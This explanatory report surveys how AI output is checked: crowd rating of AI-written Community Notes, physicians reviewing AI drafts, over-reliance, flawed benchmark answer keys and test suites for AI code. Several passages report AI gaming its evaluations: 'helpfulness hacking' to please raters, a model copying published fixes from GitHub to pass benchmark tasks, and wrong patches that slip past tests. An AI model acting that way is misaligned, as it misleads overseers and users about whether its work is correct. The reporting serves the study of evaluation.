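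R Street counted 7,040 AI notes that had too few raters and projected that about 6,193 of them would pass if enough people rated them, roughly doubling the number of AI notes on display. The projection applies each writer's success rate among notes that reached a verdict, 88.8% overall, to these notes. But that rate excludes about 15,500 notes that had enough ratings and got stuck because support was one-sided. X displayed about 26% of all AI notes with enough ratings. At that rate, about 1,800 of the 7,040 would pass.

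Notes that get a verdict usually wait hours for it. The median was 6.0 hours after submission for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones, and a tenth of the notes that got a verdict waited about 45 hours or more. These figures exclude the time before somebody submits a note. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found a median of 10.4 hours from the post to the first note and another 7.2 hours to a verdict. A vote this slow could correct a briefing that the transport office had already published, but it would be little use to an official who needs the briefing this afternoon.

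The cost per verdict depends on what a volunteer's time is worth. R Street assumes 1.5 minutes per rating and $15 an hour, so each rating costs 37.5 cents and ten cost $3.75. But many ratings go to notes that X never displays. Dividing all the ratings by the number of notes displayed gives 304 ratings (about $114) per displayed AI note and 908 (about $340) per displayed human note.

R Street puts the cost of a professional at $55.11 an hour and guesses that one note takes between 20 minutes and two hours, or $18 to $110. On these assumptions, the crowd costs more than the professional, though it looks cheap because X doesn't pay its contributors.

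R Street's headline estimate, that AI writers saved $577,000 to $3.4 million of professional labour over seven months, has a related problem. The low figure is the cost of writing all 31,464 AI notes at 20 minutes each, including the four in five that X didn't display. Counting only the 5,673 displayed notes reduces the range to about $104,000 to $625,000. R Street also values the time volunteers spent rating AI notes at $646,500, but subtracts only $103,500 from the saving, for the ratings that called a note unnecessary.

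In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions and vote on the answers, banned answers written with it. Its moderators explained that these answers were often wrong, usually looked good, and were so easy to produce that volunteers couldn't keep up. They called the ban temporary, but it became a standing rule in the site's help pages, and it also forbids using a model to reword an answer. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024) found incorrect information in 52% of the answers an early version of ChatGPT gave to 517 of the site's questions. Programmers in the paper's small user study overlooked the incorrect information 39% of the time.

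X chose instead to limit how many notes each AI writer can submit per day. It scores a writer by taking the share of its notes rated helpful and subtracting the share rated not helpful, leaving out notes that hardly anyone has rated. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day and a score of 20% allows 500, so writers that waste raters' time can submit fewer notes. The Community Writer also deletes its own notes when early ratings look bad. In June 2026, its notes received 22% of all ratings and made up 52% of displayed notes.

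### Helpful notes and correct notes

X's raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. To measure the difference, Wu and colleagues took 634 health notes rated "helpful" and 634 rated "not helpful", all written by people. GPT-4.1 judged whether the cited sources were relevant to the post and, if so, whether the note distorted them. Of the helpful notes, 75.24% passed both steps, 10.7% failed because the sources were irrelevant, and 14.0% failed because the note misrepresented them. Only 44.32% of the unhelpful notes passed, so the votes carry some information about accuracy.

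The 75% figure is the share of helpful notes that GPT-4.1 rated as supported by their sources, not the share that were true. A note that accurately repeated a mistaken source would pass. GPT-4.1 was also given only one passage per source, a few hundred words that software had picked for their similarity to the post, so a note could fail because its support was elsewhere on the page. Three graduate students approved 99 of 100 of its verdicts, but they were reading the same passages.

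An accurate note can also have a useless citation. One post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. Voters approved a note that cited a general page about heart disease, which didn't mention COVID-19 vaccines. A note like this can count as accurate despite its citation, which may be why an earlier study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, cited by Miller and colleagues, found 97% of them entirely accurate.

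In Li and Bakker's data, raters who liked a note were more likely to praise its sources if an AI had written it (58.2% against 51.2% for human notes). Raters who disliked a note were less likely to call it argumentative or biased if it was AI-written (15.4% against 22.3%). But they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0% against 22.6%), and chance could explain the difference. So the AI writer's higher ratings seem to come from sourcing and tone. The praise for its sources had some basis, since the outlets it cited also scored higher on independent ratings of reliability.

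In Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, a user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a ranking. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, had experts check some of the answers using web searches. The experts agreed with the users' choices 72% to 83% of the time, almost as often as two experts agreed with each other (79% to 90%).

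But style also affects votes. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), the arena's researchers added the length and formatting of answers to their ranking formula and found that longer answers won more often. Adjusting for style moved some small, chatty models down the ranking and some larger ones up. The votes for longer answers weren't necessarily mistakes, because a longer answer may also contain more of what the user wanted. An arena vote also only compares two answers, so a wrong answer can win if the other one is wrong too.

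The best evidence for lay crowds comes from studies that asked people directly about accuracy. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Americans rate news articles from their headlines and opening sentences, and had three professional fact-checkers research the same 207 articles. The average rating from a small, politically balanced group matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched each other. This is impressive for people who had done no research, but it partly reflects how much the fact-checkers disagreed.

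Godel and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the mob*, got a less encouraging result using 135 popular stories that people judged within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple vote counts nor machine-learning models built on the votes performed as well as professionals. Crowds may do worse on fresh news because less information is available. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with about 194,000 participants. People rated true news as clearly more accurate than false news. They were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, so a crowd like that would make more false rejects than false accepts.

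These findings don't carry over directly to AI answers. The false stories in such studies mostly came from people, and a headline from a dubious site often looks dubious, but a wrong sentence in the speed-limit briefing would read just like the right ones. The researchers also decided who rated what and could balance the groups, whereas volunteers on X choose which notes to rate.

### Thin voting and organised voting

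Truong and colleagues tested the bridging algorithm on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they knew. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished in every scenario. The two tests differed in other ways too, so sparse ratings may not account for the whole increase. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published notes were unhelpful.

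Many real notes are on polarising subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (2026). They argue that requiring cross-party support causes the undermoderation. A correct note stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it, so false rejects are built into the method. AI writers may reduce the problem a little. In R Street's data, X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on politics and 5.7% of human ones, though again the notes were not on the same posts.

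A small group can also block notes on purpose. In the simulations, no helpful note got through once about 12% of raters consistently voted down notes they knew to be helpful, even without coordinating. X's filter removes raters who often disagree with the outcome, but enough bad raters shifted the outcome towards their own votes, so the filter no longer removed them. The simulations leave out some of X's other defences, so the real threshold may differ from 12%.

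People sometimes organise to sway crowd votes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that refuted a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy and earned a helpful rating in about three hours. The account behind the story then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down. About a day later, the note had lost its helpful rating. Nobody can be sure that the appeal caused this, but the reporters found at least twenty other similar appeals from that channel and another.

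X has since extended its detection of coordinated voting. According to the statement Social Media Today quotes, suspicious ratings no longer count toward a note being rated helpful. This covers campaigns to promote a note, but it doesn't clearly cover campaigns to take one down, like the one on Telegram.

Raters who ask a model for the answer can also make a crowd vote less accurate, and this problem is harder to notice. Suppose three of the five voters in the transport office's poll paste the briefing into the same chatbot and copy its verdict. Three votes are a majority, so the chatbot's verdict always wins. If it is right 70% of the time, the crowd's accuracy falls from 84% to 70%, but the tally still looks like five separate opinions. If the chatbot also wrote the briefing, the vote is hardly an outside check.

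It is unclear how often this happens on Community Notes. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the human-written notes cited Grok, the chatbot built into X. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on a paid summarising task used a language model. Rating a note takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters may be less tempted to use one.

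### Why X keeps the rating human

Li and colleagues, several of whom work for X, argued in 2025 for letting AI write notes while only people decide which ones to display. They say that trust in Community Notes depends much more on who judges the notes than on who writes them. If software also judged the notes, they could become another kind of top-down fact-checking, which large parts of the public already distrust. Another reason to keep people as judges is that model judges tend to share errors with model writers.

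The drawback of this choice is that raters remain scarce while AI writers multiply. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. R Street proposes adding AI raters, trained to represent different political viewpoints, whose ratings would count less than people's. Li and colleagues would rather give human raters better tools. They suggest, for example, having one AI attack a note and another defend it, with the rater deciding which has the better case. This would help raters reject notes that merely sound good, though both AIs could still miss the same error.

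Li and colleagues also warn of "helpfulness hacking", where a model learns to write notes that people like whether or not they are true. They still propose training writers on raters' verdicts, by predicting how different kinds of user would rate a note and rewarding the model for a high predicted note term. The Community Writer already does something similar. One of its two writing models had extra training on Community Notes data, and the system chooses among drafts using a model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful. If its display rate rises, the votes can't show whether its notes have become more accurate or it has become better at pleasing raters, because it is learning to win those votes.

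## Expert review

The transport office can also ask someone who knows the subject instead of holding a vote. Expert review covers several procedures that differ in cost and in the errors they expose.

An expert can correct a draft before sending it on. This works best for errors visible on the page, such as a wrong dose or date. Omissions are harder to notice because there is no text to correct.

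Experts can approve or reject an answer without spending time rewriting it, as software maintainers do when they decide whether to accept AI-written code. But an approval doesn't show whether the expert spent an hour or ten seconds on the answer.

Grading against written criteria takes longer and leaves a better record. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), two physicians scored each diagnostic exercise out of 19 without knowing whether a clinician or a model had written the answer. Answers earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. A criterion like "findings against the diagnosis" makes the grader look for something the answer may have left out, but an error that no criterion covers can still get through. Detailed review is also expensive. In *Artificial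 intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each received $1,000 to review 80 patient visits, or $12.50 a visit. They marked every diagnosis or order they disagreed with and listed any that were missing.

In the most demanding procedure, the expert works out an answer before seeing the model's. This takes about as long as doing the job without AI, but it gives the expert an answer to compare with the model's. A road-safety engineer who has already listed the usual reasons for a fall in injuries will notice if the briefing ignores an unusually bad year before the change. The comparison can't reveal a mistake that the engineer and the model both make.

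### Editing AI replies to patients

More than 100 US health systems use AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, often by drafting replies to patients' messages for a clinician to edit and send. Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians catch errors in such drafts, in a simulation study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that dismissed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening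 complication of diabetes) as a stomach bug.

Of 20 physicians who reviewed four faulty drafts, 13 to 15 missed each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Only five flagged the error involving ketoacidosis. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each faulty draft without any edits. Another four to eight changed something but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would misjudge those cases.

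All but one of the physicians sent at least one message containing an error. Yet in a survey afterwards, 95% called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 75% said they were safe to use and 70% said they were accurate.

Before review, 14 of the 18 drafts (78%) had no planted error. If the physicians added no new errors, their editing raised that share to about 85%.

The simulation was small, with physicians from one hospital system and only one example of each kind of error, and no real patient was waiting for a reply. In practice, physicians might be more careful, or they might be less careful because serious errors may be rarer in real drafts than the simulation's four in 18. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many sound drafts in the simulation had already made the physicians less attentive. No group answered the messages without drafts, so there is no way to tell how many of these physicians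 would have missed the ketoacidosis on their own.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's judgments of teaching videos also missed many planted errors. They caught 44% of them and objected to 10% of the correct judgments. They caught 51% of the errors where the system had reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of those where it had overlooked something that was. With *s* at 0.90 and *f* at 0.56, acceptance by one of these experts multiplies the odds that a judgment is right by only about 1.6. The figure for the model judges in Iyengar's maths data was about 1.8, though on a different task.

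### Whether editing saves time

Editing an AI draft can take a doctor longer than writing a reply from scratch. In a 2026 study, Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with real replies, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that the drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or wrong medical details and failed to ask follow-up questions. When a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea, her physician asked whether she might be pregnant, while the AI draft discussed adjusting her diet.

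Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. But he thinks a physician who has to change 75% of a draft may spend longer than if they had written the reply from scratch. He guesses that the changes need to fall below 30% before the benefit is substantial. Adapting the models to how individual physicians write cut the amount of editing by 26%. The researchers have so far measured how much text physicians would need to change, and plan to measure how long the changes take.

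*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), a New York study, followed 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024 using audit logs, which record what users do in a hospital's software. They used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients, and better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%. Replies took 6.76% less time with the drafts. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per reply.

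Time spent reading unused drafts can easily cancel that saving. A clinician who uses one draft in five and glances at each of the other four for five seconds loses the 20 seconds saved. The New York system also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. Staff chose which drafts to use, so some of the measured saving may come from using them on easier messages.

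The staff preferred concise drafts and may have discarded many for being too long, so a low rate of use doesn't show that they were checking carefully. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a similar pattern in other hospital pilots. Clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and saved time only in some pilots.

### Over-reliance and attempts to reduce it

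Over-reliance means accepting an AI answer with less scrutiny than its error rate warrants. Experienced experts are less prone to it but still affected. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

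Training doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically, diagnosed six written cases with optional access to ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three faulty cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

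A more promising remedy is to have people answer before they see the AI's advice. A 2026 experiment randomly assigned trainee teachers to judge scenarios before or after seeing AI recommendations, some of them misleading. Those who judged first were less susceptible to the misleading advice (*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*).

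The trial by Everett and colleagues seems to contradict this. Seventy US physicians worked on up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

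But the model alone scored 87% on these cases, so physicians could do well just by agreeing with it, even if they relied on it too much. The experiment with trainee teachers is better evidence of whether people catch errors because it tested misleading advice separately. Even in Everett and colleagues' trial, when physicians answered first and then saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases, though they rose in 36%.

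The trial also showed that the model's answer was affected by whether the physician answered first. Physicians who did so pasted their answers into the chat before asking for the AI's opinion. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list in 48% of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3% of 29 cases where the model answered first. The model sometimes followed the physician's answer even when instructed to ignore it. An office that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the expert's answer out of the prompt.

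*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and an AI system each assess the case alone, and a person approves the final choice. This gave more accurate decisions than having the AI advise a person, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin flip. The advantage held even in a comparison of more than 50,000 human choices where the AI explained its advice.

Answering everything first takes a lot of work, so researchers have also tried smaller interruptions, called cognitive forcing functions, that make people think before they can continue. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and added no mental load. Participants thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful, so reviewers' preferences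 may be a poor basis for choosing an aid.

These interruptions don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such interruptions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The interruptions were especially ineffective for participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

There is less evidence about warnings. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which users trusted a model less and were more accurate when it expressed doubt in the first person. Everett and colleagues reminded all their participants that the AI could be wrong, so their trial can't show whether the reminder helped.

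### What to show the reviewer

Irons and colleagues at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, tested which material helps people check an AI answer. They recruited 162 members of the US public, so the results may not hold for experts. Participants judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

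One group could open the full article. Another group saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer. The last group saw an explanation from a language model that the researchers had asked to justify the answer. They told participants that a different AI had checked it.

The researchers report how often each group accepted answers and how often its verdicts were correct. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, readers can use those two figures to estimate the rates of false accepts and false rejects.

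| What participants saw | Seconds per correct verdict | Correct verdicts | Answers accepted | False accept rate (calculated) | False reject rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

The passages cut review time by more than a quarter, with little or no loss of overall accuracy. The explanations cut it further, but participants who saw them accepted about three in five of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect most of this problem because these participants also rejected very few right answers, and most answers were right. They were about as confident in their verdicts as the other groups.

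When answers summarised or listed several points, reviewers judged them more accurately with the full article than with the explanations. The full article may also have helped more than the passages, which can leave out part of the evidence, but that difference could be due to chance.

Participants who saw an explanation couldn't open the article, so they had, in effect, a model judge's opinion and no evidence to check it against. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation can make checking easier by pointing to a line in the source, but a persuasive one given without the source mostly encourages people to agree.

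In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with either no AI help or one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points, and a ranked list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but chance could explain both gains.

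Spitzer and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time if they saw the plain diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80%, against 75% for the plain diagnosis), which could account for part of the gain from showing the reasoning. The harm from ranked lists of diagnoses is clearer. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw a list followed its top diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because a list of alternatives looks like a doctor's own careful reasoning.

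Linking each part of an answer to its source can also help reviewers. MIT's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* (2024) describes SymGen, a tool that has the model write a reference to a table cell wherever it would otherwise write a value. Ordinary software then copies the value into the text. A reviewer can hover over a number to see where it came from, and people in a small user study checked answers about 20% faster. The copying can't introduce a typing error, but the model may still cite the wrong cell. SymGen works only with data in tables, so it would suit the town's collision counts but not the journal article.

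### Errors in the experts' own answers

Researchers can count an expert's mistakes only if they know the right answers, which usually come from other experts. These answer keys can be unreliable. In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing language models. It found that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

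Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, then ran its own check and found a rate of 18%. The rate rose to 25% when one expert's objection was enough to count a question as disputed. The number of experts who had to object may therefore explain part of the gap between the two audits.

The exam's makers also selected questions on which models disagreed with the official answer, which favours questions with wrong official answers. As models improve, these wrong answers account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 official answers are wrong. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly will disagree with about 95 of the correct official answers and nearly all of the 50 wrong ones, so about a third of its apparent errors are errors in the answer key. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the share is about 84%.

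In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a Yale-led audit of six physics benchmarks, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty and graduate researchers examine problems in their own subfields. Of the 308 errors that they traced to a cause, 194 came from a flawed question or official answer, 95 from the grading and only 19 from the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had it in the equivalent form (√6/18)*P*.

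GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a condensed matter physics benchmark rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after the experts repaired the benchmark, keeping 49 of its 50 questions. The model's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the experts had removed 86 of that part's 202 questions, so the scores before and after cover different sets of questions.

On four of the six benchmarks, the auditors examined only questions that graders had marked wrong on every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, so they would have missed any wrong official answer that the model also gave. They also reviewed the model's answers, and relying on them too heavily could have swayed some verdicts in the model's favour. One benchmark's official solutions weren't available, so the auditors derived their own.

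Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, had the same problem with a new test. They collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, first appeared to get several wrong. When the researchers went back to the specialists who had contributed those problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer was right in every case where a solution was corrected. It finally scored 49 out of 50, at an average cost of less than $3 a problem.

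The specialists worked out their answers without seeing Astra's, and the disagreements between the two exposed errors the specialists had missed in their own work. This method can therefore check the expert as well as the model, provided someone investigates each disagreement before deciding who is wrong.

### Reviewing a model that knows more

In several medical trials, physicians using AI did no better than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which median scores were 76% with a language model and 74% without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial on managing patients' care, in which GPT-4 raised physicians' scores but slowed them down, and physicians using it didn't necessarily do better than the model alone.

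An expert who is less accurate than the model can improve on its answers, but only by handling disagreements well. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly and the expert 80%, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. Out of 100 questions, both are right on 72, only the model is right on 18, only the expert is right on 8, and both are wrong on 2. An expert who always overrules the model brings accuracy down to 80%. To beat the model's 90%, the expert has to pick the right side in more than 18 of the 26 disputes where one of them is right, or about 70%. Picking the right side in all 26 would raise accuracy to 98%.

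The expert may also know something the model was never told, as when a physician remembers that a patient stopped taking a drug last month. An expert can judge whether a question was worth asking, too. Chandra and colleagues say current AI agents lack physicists' taste in problems and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. They base this on experience and conversations, and say they can't quantify it.

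Some of a strong model's mistakes are also easier to find than to avoid. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol still usually missed after the repairs. On one, the model correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. A reviewer could catch this by rereading the question, even without being able to derive the numbers.

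On another question, the model accepted a claim about superconductivity that fails in an extreme case the question explicitly allowed. On a third, it copied a minus sign from a paper about a related but different quantity in three of its four attempts. A reviewer can look for such errors by trying extreme cases and checking whether a borrowed result applies. The road-safety engineer might find no fault in the briefing's statistics but notice that the neighbouring city lowered its limit only on residential streets, while the town plans to include its main roads.

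## Running tests on AI-written code

The road-safety engineer has to read the briefing to judge it, but a programmer can check the script behind its 23% figure by running it. A test is a small program that gives the code an input and compares the result with the expected one, and a set of tests is called a test suite. Testing avoids having to judge whether the code looks right, though someone still has to choose the inputs and know the correct results.

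### What happens in a test run

Most research on this check uses repairs to real software. In SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, a model receives a bug report or feature request from an open-source project and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs the tests that came with the developers' own fix. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor with 731 public tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how one run works.

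The software starts a container, an isolated environment that holds the project as it was before the fix. It applies the model's patch and adds the tests, which the model hasn't seen. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass with the patch, so they check whether the patch makes the intended change. Pass-to-pass tests passed before and must still pass, so they check whether the patch broke something else. A program reads the output and accepts the patch only if all these tests pass.

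The original benchmark ran the tests in the same container the model had worked in, so anything the model left behind could change the results. Dan and colleagues copy only the patch into a fresh container. They also cut off network access, because the developers' fixes are public. Before that, one frontier model copied the published fix word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks.

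Test output can also be misread, especially when a test never runs. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) dropped 35 tasks from another benchmark because that benchmark's software counted skipped tests as passes. One SWE-Bench Pro task instead counted a skipped test as a failure, although the test couldn't run only because the container lacked a piece of software. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a patch to the test-running program pytest that stopped it from starting. None of the four tests ran, so the results gave no grounds for accepting or rejecting the patch.

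### A wrong function that passes three tests

Suppose the transport office wants the number of injuries in a typical year, so that one unusually bad year doesn't distort the comparison. The official asks a model for a function that returns the median, the middle value when the counts are in order. With an even number of years, the median is halfway between the two middle values. The model writes:

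```
def typical_year(counts):
    return sorted(counts)[len(counts) // 2]
```

The function sorts the counts and returns the middle one. If there are two middle counts, it mistakenly returns the higher one.

| Yearly injuries | Expected | Returned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210, 190, 200 | 200 | 200 | Pass |
| 180 | 180 | 180 | Pass |
| 150, 200, 200, 250 | 200 | 200 | Pass |
| 150, 180, 220, 250 | 200 | 220 | Fail |

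This function would pass a suite with only the first three tests. The third test has an even number of years, but the function passes it because the two middle values are equal. Line coverage, the share of the code's lines that the tests run, doesn't reveal the gap, because the function has one working line and the first test alone brings coverage to 100%.

A test can also require behavior that the request didn't specify. For example, a test might give the function an empty list and pass only if the function returns 0. The official never said what should happen when there is no data, so a correct function that reports an error would fail. Such tests lower *s*, the share of right answers that pass, whereas leaving inputs out of the tests raises the false accept rate *f*.

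### What tests cost

The four tests above would finish in a fraction of a second, but suites for whole applications can take much longer. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) set a limit of one hour on two processor cores. Running only the relevant tests helps. Dan and colleagues did this on 253 tasks and eliminated timeouts and memory failures.

The computing is usually cheap. Rajan spent $14.36 on model calls and a few hours of container time checking patches for 49 repair tasks in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a study of whether tests accept wrong patches.

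Writing the tests costs more than running them. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), 18 people with help from AI or a testing guide wrote 798 tests in 22.7 hours of recorded work, about 1.7 minutes per test. At an assumed $60 an hour, each test cost about $1.70. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, AI agents wrote a test suite for a whole application in 4 to 37 minutes, at an average cost of between 3 cents and $10.56.

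Somebody may also need to check the tests. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers review 200 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with suspected faults, which took 404 hours, or about two hours per task. That effort can be worthwhile for software that will change often, since the same suite can check every later version, but it is harder to justify for a script that the transport office will run once.

### Tests that check too little

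Gao gives a real example of a false accept. Django, a framework for building websites, has a component that sends a program's messages to the screen. Messages can wait in a queue, and the "flush" command is supposed to send them immediately, but in one version it did nothing. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote a patch that flushed the queue after every message but left the flush command itself broken.

The official test wrote a message, gave the flush command, wrote another message and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. Writing the messages had triggered a flush, so the patch passed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after the first message and then gave the flush command, the patch failed. The patch also crashed on outputs that can't be flushed, which the old code had handled.

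Estimates of how often wrong patches pass the tests vary widely. Rajan examined 1,344 patches from five leading models that had passed the tests of DeepSWE, another repair benchmark. In 542 of them, the code behaved differently from the developers' solution on something the instructions covered, but many such differences are harmless. Two model reviewers both marked 47 of the patches as wrong, and a stricter model review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of the total. The same paper reports an error rate of 6.9% among passing patches that had been used to train an open coding model. It also cites TestJack, another audit, which rejected 43.5% of the passing DeepSWE attempts it examined.

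TestJack's 43.5% and Rajan's 0.9% come from different models, but the different rules for confirming an error probably explain more of the gap. TestJack writes new tests for requirements that a patch may violate and keeps those that the developers' solution passes. These tests can still require details that nobody asked for, so 43.5% may be too high. Rajan counted an error only when three model verdicts agreed, with no person labelling the patches, and describes 0.9% as a lower bound.

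### Tests that demand too much

Many benchmark tests are too strict because developers wrote them to confirm one particular fix. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the instructions were to use a folder's name when an application's own name was missing. Two of the four AI set-ups that Dan and colleagues tried did so and returned "Sample.app". The test required "Sample" because the developers' fix also removed the ".app" ending, a step that was not in the instructions.

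OpenAI found many problems of this kind in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark it had recently recommended. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 tasks screened by people. The older benchmark had become contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the tasks or solutions in training. By October 2026, OpenAI had audited SWE-Bench Pro as well and retracted the recommendation.

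OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit of 731 tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for each task and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests, read the surrounding code and study how earlier attempts had failed, which helped them tell truly missing requirements from those a programmer could infer from the rest of the project. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken.

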